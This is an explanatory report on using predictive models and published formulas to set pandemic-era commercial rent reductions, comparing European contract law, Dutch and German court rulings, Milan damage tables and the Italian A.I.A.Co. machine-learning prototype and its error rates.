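# Predictive Models for Contract Adjustments in Civil Disputes: Fairness, Transparency and Accountability

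## What contract adjustment is and what a predictive tool does

Contract adjustment is a change to the terms of a contract, usually its price, which a court makes or the parties agree on after circumstances have changed. For example, a shop tenant signs a lease for several years, then the government closes the shop during a lockdown. The tenant loses most of their income but still owes the full rent, so they ask to pay less until trade recovers. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for an invented case of this sort. A tenant in Bari who runs sports facilities pays 5,600 euros a month in rent and loses 85% of his income for nine months because of the lockdown. The rent makes up 65% of the landlord's yearly income, so a large cut would shift much of the loss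 to the landlord.

The law may allow a reduction without giving any rule for its size. Researchers have therefore built models that learn from the figures judges chose in other cases and propose a figure for the new one. The proposal is not binding, and a judge, a mediator or the parties may use or ignore it.

### Ending a lease or changing it

The law's older response to an event that ruins a bargain is to end the contract. Szalai and Menyhárd (2025), in *Adaptation Mechanisms in Private Law*, call the doctrine of impossibility a "black or white" answer, because the contract either binds or does not, and parties who want something in between have to negotiate it themselves. Ending the contract suits a single sale better than a long lease, where people invest early and earn the money back over years. A court in Rome explained in an order of 27 August 2020, which Lopilato (2025) reprints in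 *Lezione Diritto Civile*, that termination would destroy a restaurant's goodwill and the business would close.

Adjustment has a drawback too. No contract covers every future event, because identifying each one and bargaining over it is too expensive. Szalai and Menyhárd concede that a court that fills the gap afterwards may leave a party in a contract it would never have signed. European codes weigh these two drawbacks differently.

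Under section 313 of the German Civil Code, a party may demand that a contract be adjusted if the circumstances on which it was based have changed significantly and the parties would have agreed on different terms, or not contracted at all, had they foreseen the change (*Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch) (selection)*, English text, Edward Elgar Publishing). It must also be unreasonable to hold one party to the original terms, given how the contract or statute distributes the risk. The section allows termination only if adjustment is impossible or would be unreasonable for one party. German courts developed this doctrine in the 1920s, long before the legislature codified it (Rösler, 2007, *Hardship in German Codified Private Law*).

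French courts, by contrast, refused for more than a century to modify contracts because circumstances had changed. The Court of Cassation laid down this rule in the Canal de Craponne case of 1876, and Philippe, in a presentation for the European Law Institute, traces it up to the reform of 2016. The new article 1195 of the French Civil Code, translated in the French Ministry of Justice's *The Law of Contract* (2016), lets a party ask the other to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made performance excessively onerous and that party did not accept the risk. The party must keep performing during the talks, so a shopkeeper who relies on the article still owes the full rent. If the talks fail, the two may agree to end the contract or to ask the court together to adapt it. If they cannot agree on either within a reasonable time, one of them alone may ask the court to revise the contract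 or end it.

In the Netherlands, article 6:258 of the Civil Code lets a court, at one party's request, modify a contract or set it aside, even retroactively, when unforeseen circumstances mean that the other party may not in fairness expect it to continue unchanged. Hijma (2012), in *The role of the court and of the parties*, points out that both the legislature and the Dutch Supreme Court want judges to use this power sparingly, so a case will rarely meet the conditions.

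Italy has no general article of this kind. Article 1467 of its Civil Code lets the party under an excessive burden ask for termination, and lets the other party avoid termination by offering fair new terms. Some Italian scholars derive a duty to renegotiate from the code's clauses on good faith and from the constitutional principle of solidarity, while others deny that it exists. *Pandemia e locazioni commerciali* (Gorini, 2022) takes a middle position, arguing that good faith may oblige landlord and tenant to renegotiate but does not entitle a judge to rewrite the lease. The August 2020 ruling from Rome went further and cut the restaurant's rent. Four weeks earlier, another Rome ruling had refused a cut on the ground that debtors bear the risk of their own shortage of cash, even during a lockdown.

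In judgment no. 16113 of 16 June 2025, the Italian Supreme Court stated that a tenant under an excessive burden may seek termination but has no general right to have a judge reduce the rent, and that only the landlord may save the lease, by offering to modify it fairly. Verdicchio (2026), in *Sopravvenienze e potere giudiziale di riduzione del canone locatizio*, finds this conclusion blunt, though he also doubts that good faith can give judges the power to rewrite contracts. If lower courts follow the judgment, fewer judges will set a reduced rent at the tenant's request, and the figure a predictive tool proposes will be useful mainly in negotiation, in mediation, and to a judge deciding whether a landlord's offer is fair.

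### Why the amount is harder than the right to relief

None of these four provisions sets a percentage. Once a judge accepts that the rent should fall, they decide the size of the cut by equitable assessment, which means setting an amount that is fair in the particular case when no rule fixes it. Judges also do this with contractual penalties. A French court may reduce a penalty that is manifestly excessive, and a German court may reduce a disproportionate one to a reasonable amount.

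The Rome restaurant shows how wide the range can be. Its rent was 96,000 euros a year, or 8,000 a month. The tenant asked for 50% off from April 2020 to March 2021, or 48,000 euros. The landlord's lawyer spoke of 30% off for March, April and May 2020, or 7,200 euros. The judge ordered 40% off for April and May and 20% off for the next ten months, or 22,400 euros in all. The order gives reasons for relief: revenue had fallen by some 136,555 euros over three months compared with the year before, a tax credit covered little of that, and limits on the number of customers continued after reopening. But it doesn't explain why those facts justify reductions of 40% and 20% rather than, say, 50% and 10%.

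Verdicchio finds the figures somewhat arbitrary and reports a proposal by the legal scholar Paolo Gallo to tie the rent cut to the fall in the tenant's turnover, which would at least be a rule. Verdicchio objects that if good faith justifies this rule, it should also protect a tenant who loses money year after year for ordinary reasons. By the same logic, a landlord who shares the losses could ask for a share of the profits.

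In 2020 the Italian legislature did set a default rent cut for privately owned gyms, pools and other sports premises. The statute presumed a cut of 50% from March to July 2020, unless one of the parties proved that a different amount was right. The invented tenant in Bari could probably have relied on it for those months, but a bookshop next door could not. Verdicchio considers that difference unreasonable. The amount remained unsettled for other premises and other months.

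Sometimes the parties' proposals differ in kind as well as amount. Hijma uses a real dispute in which the department-store group KBB had promised the city of Utrecht a large Bijenkorf, its luxury brand, and then found that the city's population had grown less than expected and that purchasing power had declined. In his simplified version, the city insists on a three-storey Bijenkorf, KBB offers a three-storey store under its cheaper HEMA brand, and the court thinks a two-storey Bijenkorf would be best. Hijma argues that the court should choose whichever party's solution comes closest to what fairness requires, and that it may choose its own only if a party asks in general terms for "a reduction".

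A judge decides on what the parties have demanded and proved, has to find a legal ground for the result, and gives reasons for it to a party who may well dislike it. A mediator has no power to decide and looks for terms that both sides will accept. These may include terms nobody could have won in court, such as a longer lease in return for a year of lower rent. One person can do some of both. The Rome judge, for example, first proposed a settlement and postponed the hearing to allow time for it, and ruled only afterwards.

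The proposed figure is therefore used differently in and out of court. In court, Parton and colleagues want the judge to treat it as a "second opinion", which the judge may reject and which never replaces the reasons for the decision. Out of court, the parties use it to forecast what a judge would probably order, which helps them decide whether to take an offer. If either party does not accept the figure, they reach no agreement and the dispute goes to court, as it would have anyway.

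### Predicting a number from earlier decisions

Attempts to predict judges' decisions with arithmetic are older than machine learning. In 1957 Fred Kort published a formula that turned the facts of a case into numbers and used them to separate cases decided one way from cases decided the other. Parton and colleagues count this among the first contributions to the field. Daniel Martin Katz named the field quantitative legal prediction in 2012, and had in mind the questions clients bring to lawyers about whether they have a case, how large their exposure is, and what the matter will cost. Much of the later work that Parton and colleagues review predicts a yes or a no, such as whether a judge will grant asylum or whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Their own prototype, A.I.A.Co., is meant to predict an amount, the size of a rent cut.

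A few invented cases are enough to show how such a model learns. Suppose that judges have decided seven rent disputes.

| Case | Use | Loss of income | Public support | Judge's cut | Model's figure | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | 40% | No | 20% | | |
| B | Training | 60% | Yes | 20% | | |
| C | Training | 80% | No | 40% | | |
| D | Training | 50% | Yes | 15% | | |
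| E | Test | 90% | No | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| F | Test | 70% | Yes | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| G | Test | 20% | No | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The loss of income and the public support are *features*, the facts about a case that the model receives as input. The judge's cut is the *label*, the decision the model has to reproduce. Cases A to D are the *training data*. A simple model can work out from them the rule that the cut is half the loss of income, minus ten points if the tenant received support. Finding a rule that turns features into a number is called *regression*; if the answer is a category, such as granted or refused, it is called *classification*. The rule comes from the four decisions, not from an expert, and four other decisions would have produced a different one.

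The rule fits cases A to D exactly, but that is no evidence of quality because it was derived from those cases. It has to be tested on the *test data*, cases E to G, whose labels were not used in training. Its errors there are 10, 5 and 0 points, so its *mean absolute error* is 5 points. This is the average distance between the model's figure and the judge's, ignoring direction. On a monthly rent of 5,600 euros, an error of 5 points is 280 euros.

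An error of 5 points has to be judged against a *baseline*, a very simple predictor that a model has to beat to be useful. One common baseline is to predict the median cut from the training data, here 20%, for every tenant. On the three test cases this baseline misses by 35, 0 and 10 points, an average of 15, so the model has learned something. In case F, though, the baseline is exactly right and the model is not. One dispute provides very little evidence about which method is better, and three provide hardly more.

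The table also shows how such a tool can score reasonably well and still get individual cases wrong. In case E the tenant would pay 10 points more than the judge thought right, and in case F the landlord would receive 5 points less. A model that always erred against tenants could have the same average score. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with the judges, not that the outcomes were fair.

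The parties also need to see where a figure comes from. Either side can argue with a formula like "half the loss, minus ten points", but it is much harder to argue with a model that combines dozens of features in ways nobody can follow. Parton and colleagues hold that the parties must know the mechanism and the relevant data beforehand. *Quantitative legal prediction as a dispute resolution mechanism*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, treats the use of such systems in disputes as a challenge to fundamental procedural rights.

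The labels can also be biased. If the judges in cases A to D gave some tenants too little for reasons unrelated to the merits, the rule will also give too little to every later tenant like them. The test will not reveal this if the judges in cases E to G did the same. Parton and colleagues leave it to the judge to correct for any bias in the proposal, but to do that the judge has to know that the bias exists and whom it favors.

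## Adjusting a contract by published formula

A court can also publish a rule, so that no model has to infer it from earlier awards. On 24 December 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court published a formula for reducing the rent of shops, restaurants and cafés that had lost customers to pandemic restrictions. Anyone with the tenant's accounts can apply it by hand. The formula resembles the rule that the invented model inferred from cases A to D, which was half the loss with an allowance for public support, but five judges chose the formula and explained their reasons.

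### How the Dutch calculation works

The case concerned a building let to the brewer Heineken, which sublet it to a hospitality business. After the government closed the hospitality sector from 15 March to 1 June 2020, Heineken waived two months' rent for its subtenants and asked its own landlords to waive one month of the rent it owed them. The building's owner refused and sued. The judge in Roermond saw that lower courts were granting rent discounts without a settled legal basis, and asked the Supreme Court whether tenants had a right to a discount and how to calculate it.

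Amiel and Moosa (2022) reprint the ruling with a commentary. The Court presumed that parties who signed a lease before 15 March 2020 had not allowed for a pandemic, even if the lease excluded rent reductions for defects or topped up a basic rent according to turnover. The right to use the premises had lost so much value that the rent was no longer in proportion to it. As a rule, neither landlord nor tenant bore the risk of such an event, so the Court thought it best to divide the loss equally, after deducting what the state had already made good. Because so many tenants were in the same position, it then gave a general method:

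reduction = (agreed rent − share of state support attributed to rent) × percentage fall in turnover × 50%

The support is the TVL, a government grant towards a business's fixed costs. The Court worked through an example with invented amounts for one rental period.

1. Express the rent as a share of the tenant's fixed costs. A rent of €4,500 out of fixed costs of €25,000 is 18%.
2. Subtract the same share of the support from the rent. The tenant can claim €10,000, and 18% of that is €1,800, which leaves €2,700.
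3. Compare turnover with a similar period before the pandemic. It fell from €100,000 to €20,000, or by 80%, and 80% of €2,700 is €2,160.
4. Divide that amount equally. The landlord bears €1,080, so the rent falls by 24%.

With an equal split, the cut is at most half the rent, and it reaches half only if the tenant had no turnover and no support. The formula does not include profit or the landlord's mortgage. The Court allowed such matters to be considered in the last step, where fairness may require a different division because of, for example, the kind of landlord or tenant or the finances of either. BarentsKrans, a law firm that had made submissions for the Dutch retail association, infers from the ordinary rules of evidence that whoever wants a different division has to prove the grounds for it. One court later made the tenant bear 65% of the loss. In the example, the landlord would then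 bear 35% of €2,160, making the cut €756.

### What later courts did with the formula

Departures from the equal split seem to be rare, though nobody has counted how many judgments kept to 50/50. Van Lochem (2023), in *Corona en huur*, surveyed a selection of judgments up to 1 June 2023 and found that landlords and tenants often asked for a different split, usually on the ground that the other side had more money, but usually failed. He describes three departures, all against the tenant.

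The 65/35 split comes from a North Holland district court judgment of 14 December 2022. The tenant, a clothing company, claimed a rent reduction of €36,886.36 for March 2020 to January 2022, calculated with the equal split. The landlord was a private investor who said she owned no other shop property. The judge gave weight to the difference in size between the two, the fall of only 16.77% in the company's overall net turnover in 2020, the growth of its equity in 2021, and its not having qualified for the TVL. The tenant received a reduction of €25,820.45.

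Korevaar (2023), in *Annotatie bij Rechtbank Noord-Holland 14 december 2022*, understands the decision to depart from the equal split but finds the reasons surprising. The judge refused to count the company's online sales, reasoning that only the loss in the rented shop mattered, but then relied on the whole company's results to change the split. A judge in Zwolle had treated a shoe shop's ineligibility for the TVL as irrelevant. The North Holland judgment also gives no reason for choosing 35% over 30% or 40%. The formula therefore still left room for an unexplained number like the Rome judge's, but confined it to one step, where both parties could at least see what it cost them.

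In the other two cases the judges had narrower reasons. An Amsterdam judge gave the tenant of a golf club restaurant 70% of the loss, to match the ratio between turnover and rent that the parties had in mind when they signed. In Utrecht a clothing retailer had to bear 60% because it withheld financial information although it was plainly able to pay. Legal writers disagree about how freely judges should make such exceptions. Korevaar reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Supreme Court, had recommended restraint, while Amiel and Moosa are among those who would allow more exceptions.

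Most of the litigation has been about what to put into the formula. Online sales generally count only if they are directly connected with the premises, for instance if they rise when the shop closes. A judge in The Hague therefore left out H&M's online sales, which went through a Swedish company. But in the case of the electronics chain MediaMarkt, which had grown as a group, the judge considered it unreasonable to look only at the shop's own losses. Brewers and their tenants have argued over whether customers came more often in the summer of 2020 to make up for visits they had missed. A judge in Breda found too little evidence that they did. In a case about a sports shop, a judge in Dordrecht accepted that some of the extra sales after reopening were delayed purchases but could not tell how many, and so settled on half. Where a business had opened just before the pandemic and had no normal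 year for comparison, judges used forecasts, other months or national statistics.

Small changes of this kind add up. The table below applies them one at a time to the Supreme Court's example. The amounts are illustrative, but Dutch judges have made findings of each type.

| What the judge finds | Rent cut |
|---|---|
| The Supreme Court's example, unchanged | €1,080 |
| Turnover would have fallen to €70,000 without the pandemic | €964 |
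| €10,000 of online sales during the closure belongs to the shop | €945 |
| €5,000 of the listed fixed costs does not count | €900 |
| The tenant did too little to limit the loss, so the cut is 20% smaller | €864 |
| The tenant bears 65% of the loss | €756 |

If a judge made all five findings, the cut would be €360, a third of the original amount. The details can also favour the tenant. A judge in The Hague let a gym include the cost of moving its classes outdoors, and a hotel in Rotterdam that had qualified for the TVL only once did not have to deduct support it had never received.

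In a judgment of 6 December 2022, the Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2022), the city's court of appeal, made several such corrections at once. The tenants ran a Moroccan restaurant whose turnover had fallen by 16% in 2019 and was about 30% down in January and February 2020, before any restrictions. The judges accepted that the decline would have continued. Because the tenants had not explained why they waited until June 2020 to start selling takeaway, the judges also assumed takeaway sales of €4,123 a month for April and May, when the restaurant had sold nothing. They removed several unexplained items from the fixed costs, which increased the rent's share of those costs and therefore the part of the support that the tenants had to put towards rent. The court cut the rent by €10,460.62 over eighteen months, exactly the amount the landlord had calculated. The tenants had not appeared in the appeal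 and most of the landlord's figures went unchallenged, so the fixed formula gave them little protection.

Courts have also disagreed about who may use the formula. When the original dispute returned to Roermond, the judge denied Heineken any reduction because a brewer that sublets a café does not itself depend on visitors. Judges in Rotterdam granted reductions for other sublet premises. A judge in Utrecht treated the 50% discount owed to a subtenant whose business was closed as the main tenant's loss, and split that loss equally between the main tenant and its landlord, so the main tenant got 25% off its rent.

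Still, van Lochem observes that the flow of pandemic cases fell markedly after the ruling and that landlords and tenants seemed to reach agreement on their own more often. The Supreme Court had said that it also intended the method to guide negotiations. Part of the decline must be due to the end of the restrictions, which stopped new losses from arising, but a known formula plausibly made the remaining disputes easier to settle. The parties no longer had to argue about the method, only about turnover, costs and support, most of which are documented.

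### Why the German court rejected a flat half

On 12 January 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2022), decided a similar dispute in case XII ZR 8/21. The tenant, which DLA Piper's *BGH requests second round regarding proceeding on obligation to pay rent* (2022) identifies as the textile chain Kik, had to close a shop in Saxony from 19 March to 19 April 2020 and withheld the April rent of €7,854. The regional court in Chemnitz ordered it to pay in full. On appeal, the higher regional court in Dresden halved the basic rent for the days of closure, which reduced the April rent to €5,366.90. A credit for rent already paid for March lowered the amount due to €3,720.09. The court reasoned that neither party had caused or foreseen the closure, so each should carry half.

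The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that the pandemic had disturbed the basis of the contract and that the tenant did not have to bear the risk of closure alone. But section 313 also requires that the full rent be unreasonable for the tenant, which a court has to decide on all the circumstances of the case. The tenant is therefore not automatically entitled to a reduction, and the two sides need not each bear half. The Dresden judges had not established how much the closure cost the tenant, or whether it had received, or could have received, state aid. They should also have asked why the tenant, if it was in serious difficulty, had paid the full rent for every other month of 2020.

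The judgment lists what a court has to weigh:

- the fall in turnover at the rented premises, leaving aside the rest of the tenant's group;
- what the tenant did, or could have done, to limit the loss;
- state aid and insurance payments, but not loans, which the tenant must repay;
- the interests of the landlord.

The tenant has to prove its losses and its efforts to reduce them. If it says it received no aid, it must show that it tried to get some. Otherwise, the court treats it as if it had received aid. It does not have to show that its business was close to failing.

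Two of these items, turnover at the premises and state aid, are also in the Dutch formula, and Dutch judges have also considered the tenant's efforts. The two approaches differ in their starting point. The Dutch Supreme Court assumes that a closed shop has suffered a serious disturbance and presumes an equal split, which a party can try to rebut. A German tenant must first show that paying the full rent would be unreasonable, and neither party can rely on a presumed percentage. The Dutch approach is cheaper and more predictable. The German approach avoids giving a discount to a tenant who could easily have paid, but it requires more evidence in each case, and the judgment gives lower courts no weights for the factors it lists.

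Gleiss Lutz, in *Covid-19*, reads the judgment as ruling out any mechanical calculation of the amount, though half the rent remains one possible outcome. The law firm also worries about the weight placed on the tenant's efforts, because a tenant who worked hard to keep some sales should not end up worse off than one who accepted the loss. DLA Piper adds that tenants had often listed the full rent as a cost when they applied for aid, so a later reduction may oblige them to repay some of the aid.

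Under the German position, a judge may not adopt a percentage because it is customary, whether it comes from a higher court, a table or a learned model. A model that takes the tenant's turnover and aid into account avoids the worst fault of a flat 50% cut, since its figure varies with the case. But it can't settle whether the full rent is unreasonable, and the judge would still have to consider every relevant fact the model was not given. Other judges' 30% cuts to similar rents are not a circumstance of the tenant's business, so they could hardly justify the decision by themselves, but they could help a judge check a figure reached on other grounds. The Bundesgerichtshof left the trial court free to estimate under a provision of the procedural code for cases where exact proof is impractical.

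A model trained on past judgments can also go out of date. In 2021 the German appeal courts in Berlin and Cologne accepted the flat 50% rent reduction, while those in Munich, Hamm and Karlsruhe did not. LG Augsburg, in *Gewerberaummiete während der Corona-Pandemie* (2021), cut a shop's rent by 50% for the weeks of closure but not for the period of restrictions after reopening. A model trained on judgments like that one would have kept proposing 50% after January 2022, when the reasoning behind it was no longer good law. A published formula can go out of date too, but its user can see which part has to change.

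### The Milan tables

Italian courts have long used standard figures in another area of equitable assessment. Judges and lawyers in Milan compile tables for non-pecuniary damage, which is harm without a market price, such as pain or bereavement. The amount for a permanent injury rises with the degree of disability and falls with the victim's age, and the judge may increase it for particular circumstances. In judgment no. 12408 of 2011, the Italian Supreme Court made the Milan tables the national benchmark. It reasoned that equity requires courts to treat like cases alike as well as consider each case individually, and that victims in different cities should not receive different sums for the same injury.

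The tables were less precise about bereavement. For the death of a child they gave only a range, with a maximum twice the minimum, and the judge chose a figure within it. In judgment no. 10579 of 2021 the Supreme Court found this too loose. It required a table of points covering at least the ages of the victim and the survivor, how they were related, and whether they lived together. The value of a point had to be an average from earlier decisions. A judge may correct the total, or leave the table aside in an exceptional case, but has to explain why. Milan issued a points table for bereavement in 2022. Since March 2025 a government decree has provided a national table for serious injuries from road accidents and medical negligence.

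A points table whose values come from past awards resembles a simple learned model. It has features and weights, and the level of its awards comes from earlier judges' decisions. The Dutch half, by contrast, comes from an argument about who bears the risk, and would be the same if every earlier court had given 20%. Unlike with most learned models, a claimant can add up the points in the Milan table and see what each fact is worth. Italian law accepts a standard figure that the German court would probably regard with suspicion, provided the judge can depart from it. Injury claims suit standard figures better than rent disputes do, because there are very many of them and doctors can place most injuries on a common percentage scale, whereas the finances of a restaurant and a gym are much harder to compare.

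### Whether advisory scales bring judges closer together

One argument for any such scale is that the outcome should depend less on which judge hears the case. The earlier evidence, reviewed by Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues (2021) in *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, is mixed and comes mostly from American criminal courts. After the United States introduced mandatory sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, one study found that the expected difference in sentence length between two judges with comparable cases fell from 16–18% to 8–13%. Another found that the share of variation attributable to the judge rose from 4% to between 5% and 13%. A study of child support found fewer extreme awards but no general improvement in equal treatment. Comparisons before and after a reform are also limited because the judge sees facts about each case that the researcher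 does not.

The French researchers therefore gave different people the same cases. In October 2017 they asked 312 trainee judges at the national school for the judiciary to set child support in 48 short divorce cases. Each case stated the number of children, where they lived, both parents' incomes, what the mother asked for and what the father offered. A group of 151 trainees received a simplified version of the Ministry of Justice's guideline, which they could use or not. The other 161 had no guideline. Neither group knew the experiment was about guidelines.

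Average awards hardly differed, at €150.30 a month with the guideline and €146.60 without. The variance among awards in the same case was 22% lower with the guideline, at 817 compared with 1,048. This is a modest improvement, equivalent to the typical distance from the average falling from about €32 to €29. Trainees with the guideline also distinguished more sharply between cases, awarding more when the father earned much more than the mother and less when she earned more than he did. As a result, the overall variance across all 48 cases rose from 2,272 to 2,498, which is also an improvement if the guideline reflects the right criteria.

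The variance was lower with the guideline in 35 of the 48 cases and higher in the other 13, nine of which had increases too large to put down to chance. Disagreement grew most where the father earned €1,900 a month, the mother earned €1,000, and she had asked for only €150. The guideline amount in those cases exceeded her request, and French judges may not award more than a party asks for. Some trainees kept to this procedural rule and others followed the guideline. Awards above the request made up 3% of decisions without the guideline and 9% with it. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues, in the 2023 version of *Do child support guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, interpret this as a conflict between two norms, the child's interest as expressed in the guideline and the legal limits of the claim.

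The participants were trainees working on paper with settled facts, and the researchers assigned them by existing training group rather than individually. The results are good evidence that an optional scale can narrow disagreement about what given facts are worth, but they provide little evidence about disputes like the Dutch ones, where the parties mainly contest the facts that go into the scale.

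But the conflict over requests can also arise with rents. In the Moroccan restaurant's case, the landlord argued on appeal that no reduction was due for May to mid-September 2021, or at least that the tenants should bear more than half of the loss. The tenants did not reply, and the judges accepted the argument. However, they still applied an equal split for those months because the landlord's own calculation had included one.

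## How the Italian A.I.A.Co. prototype predicts a rent reduction

For rents, Italy has no equivalent of the Dutch formula or the Milan tables. The A.I.A.Co. project (Artificial Intelligence for contract law Against Covid-19) tried to fill the gap by asking judges how they would decide several hundred invented disputes and training a model on their answers. Its team of lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at the University of Chieti-Pescara, had a grant from the Italian Ministry of University and presented a prototype in 2022.

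The team picked commercial rents because Italian courts already disagreed about whether to reduce them. Parton and colleagues cite a dozen decisions that supported a cut, either because the landlord had temporarily been unable to provide everything the tenant was paying for or because good faith obliged the parties to renegotiate. They also cite three decisions against a cut.

### Invented cases and real judges

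In the full design, software would extract the relevant facts from the parties' pleadings. A model would use those facts to propose a rent reduction, which the judge would see with an explanation. The team built only the model and the explanation. They postponed the extraction software because training it from scratch to read legal documents was slow and expensive, and they used invented cases in place of real files.

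The lawyers on the team read published decisions, consulted a small group of judges and settled on 25 features. These describe the landlord, the tenant, the terms of the lease and how the pandemic affected the tenant's income. A program then drew 600 random combinations of values. The lawyers decided how often each value should come up and excluded unlikely combinations. The monthly rent, for example, had to lie between €500 and €50,000.

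Each combination became a short document in Italian, laid out like a pleading. In the first of the 600, a shoe wholesaler rents premises in Pesaro and has no other source of income. The landlord, Mario Bianchi, is a private individual whose only income is the rent of €15,400 a month, payable once a year. The lease includes no guarantee and gives the tenant no right to leave early beyond the statutory one. The wholesaler's income fell by 80% for eight months, and it received no income support and no tax credit on the rent. It has not yet paid the rent for those eight months and asks the judge for a fair reduction.

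The team emailed the documents to a panel of 30 judges. A menu below the facts let the judges order either no reduction or a reduction of between 5% and 100%. The judges returned 557 answers, 93% of those requested, and the team used these as the labels.

This method has some advantages over collecting old judgments. Every case contains the same kinds of facts, and none exposes a real litigant's finances. The judges had exactly the information the model would receive, so nothing else in a case file could have influenced their figures. The researchers could also obtain hundreds of answers on a question few courts had decided.

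But the judges were filling in a form about invented cases, in which every fact was settled before they started. Nobody argued the other side, nobody had to pay, and the judges were not asked for reasons. The menu also allowed only one percentage for the whole period, so they could not choose a two-stage cut like the one in the Rome restaurant case. The Pesaro document contains no reply from the landlord and nothing about online sales or the tenant's efforts to limit its loss, matters that Dutch landlords and tenants fought over.

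The panel was also unrepresentative of Italian judges. All but one sat in the ordinary courts. The 22 who agreed to be named include a judge of the Court of Cassation and a retired court president, but also seven trainee judges, all in Naples. Ten of the 22 worked at the Naples court. Trainees may have had little or no experience of rent disputes, and judges at the same court may share habits that judges elsewhere don't.

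### How the models turn facts into a figure

The team's preferred model is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. It might separate tenants who lost more than 60% of their income from the rest, then separate those who received support from those who did not, and so on until the groups are small. For a new case, the tree predicts the average cut in the group where that case ends up. If the Pesaro wholesaler falls into a group of eight training cases with heavy losses and no support, and the judges' cuts in those eight average 35%, the tree predicts a 35% cut.

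A single tree's prediction depends heavily on which cases are in the training data. The forest reduces this problem by growing 100 trees, each from a different random selection of the cases, and averaging their predictions. Parton and colleagues let a tree split a group only if the group held at least ten cases, which limits how finely each tree can divide the data.

They also trained a *neural network*. It takes the features as numbers and passes them through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A final node converts the output of the last layer into a number between 0 and 1, which is the proposed cut. Training adjusts the weights after every 32 cases to reduce the average error, and runs through the whole training set 200 times.

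The network has 46,849 adjustable numbers, or *parameters*: 5,632 in the first layer, 32,896 in the second, 8,256 in the third and 65 in the final node. That is about 84 parameters for each answer the judges gave. A model with so many parameters per answer can memorise its training cases, including whatever was accidental about the answers, and then do badly on new ones. A linear model multiplies each feature by one weight and adds the results to a constant, so even with all 25 features it has only 26 parameters.

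The team had only 557 answers, and setting aside a fixed test group would have wasted data, so it used *ten-fold cross-validation*. This method divides the answers into ten parts of 55 or 56. A model trains on nine parts and predicts the tenth, and the process repeats until each part has been the test once. The reported error is the average over all ten rounds.

Before the final training, the team used a first forest to measure each feature's contribution with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. They dropped four features whose contribution was below 0.00001, which is a thousandth of a percentage point, or little more than one euro on the Pesaro tenant's rent for the eight months. Test cases seem to have played a part in this selection, which they should not, but with contributions this small the effect on the results must be negligible. The remaining 21 features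 went into the final forest and network.

### How large the errors were

The forest's mean absolute error was 10.85 percentage points, and the network's was 11.19. Parton and colleagues give no margin of error for either, so the gap of a third of a point doesn't show that either model is better. They preferred the forest because it is easier to tune, more stable and less opaque, and because the usual advantages of a network disappear with so few training cases.

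On the data the team had, the linear model, with about two dozen weights, performed about as well as both other models, one of which has 46,849 parameters. The team acknowledge that they could have used the linear model or a single decision tree, either of which people can read directly. They kept the forest because they expect later versions to deal with much more complicated disputes, which a linear model is unlikely to fit. They may be right, but they had not collected data on such disputes.

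This also weakens their case against a spreadsheet. They rejected one because experts would have had to choose all the rules and parameters in advance, so nothing would be learned from judges. A linear model avoids that objection because its weights come from the judges' answers. Once the weights are known, a landlord or tenant can work out the rent reduction in a spreadsheet, as with the Milan tables.

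The models also have to beat a baseline, the best fixed guess, which was a cut of 15% in every case. The fixed guess with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, so about half of the judges' answers must have been 15% or less. The team plotted this guess's error but did not state the figure, though their other results suggest it was at most about 17.9 points. The forest's average proposal was 17.9%, and the judges' average cut was presumably close to that, so always guessing zero would give an average error of about 17.9 points. The best fixed guess cannot do worse than guessing zero.

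So the forest reduced the error of a fixed guess by at most two fifths, and perhaps by much less. Its typical error was still about 60% of the average rent cut, so the model clearly doesn't reproduce judges' figures closely. It may still be useful for distinguishing cases that deserve a large cut from those that deserve a small one or none, but an average error doesn't measure how well it does that.

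### What the error means in money

The Pesaro tenant owes €123,200 for the eight months. An average error of 10.85 percentage points on that sum is €13,367, or most of one month's rent. The table compares this with the rent reductions that some simple rules would give.

| Rule applied to the Pesaro case | Cut | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess of 15% | 15% | €18,480 |
| Dutch formula, if turnover fell by 80% | 40% | €49,280 |
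| Dutch formula, if turnover fell by 16% | 8% | €9,856 |
| *The forest's average error, for comparison* | *10.85 points* | *€13,367* |

The Dutch rows are only illustrative. With no support to deduct, the Dutch formula is half the percentage fall in turnover. The Pesaro document gives a fall in income instead, and the two can differ widely. For example, a business with a normal turnover of €100,000 and fixed costs of €80,000 earns €20,000. If its turnover drops by 16%, to €84,000, it earns €4,000, which is 80% less. If "income" in the document means turnover, the Dutch cut is 40%, and if it means profit, the cut could be as low as 8%. The judges on the panel may also have interpreted the word differently, which would have made their answers harder to predict.

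A Dutch court might not apply the formula to this tenant, since a wholesaler may not depend on visitors as a shop does. If the court did apply it, Mr Bianchi could ask for a different split because the rent is his only income. The judges on the Italian panel also saw that fact, and each could give it any weight.

If the forest predicted a 40% reduction for the wholesaler and was off by its average error, the judge's figure would be about 29% or 51%, a cut of roughly €35,900 or €62,600. The error in such a case could easily be larger. Half of the panel's answers were 15% or less, so the average error comes largely from cases with small cuts, where the forest has less room to predict too low. Tenants who lost most of their income have the most at stake, and an error figure for them alone would be more useful than the overall one.

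Whether an error of 10.85 points is too large depends on how far apart the parties are. In the Rome restaurant case, the landlord offered a reduction worth 7.5% of the year's rent, the tenant wanted 50%, and the judge ordered about 23%. A proposal 10.85 points above or below the judge's figure would have been about 34% or 12%. Both figures lie between the parties' positions, so either could have been a starting point for negotiation. If the parties had already been at 20% and 30%, neither proposal would have helped much.

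### What the error cannot separate

Some of the 10.85-point error may come from disagreement among judges rather than from the model. If half of the judges would cut a certain rent by 10% and the other half by 30%, any proposal between those figures will miss by 10 points on average, even if the model has learned everything it could about those judges.

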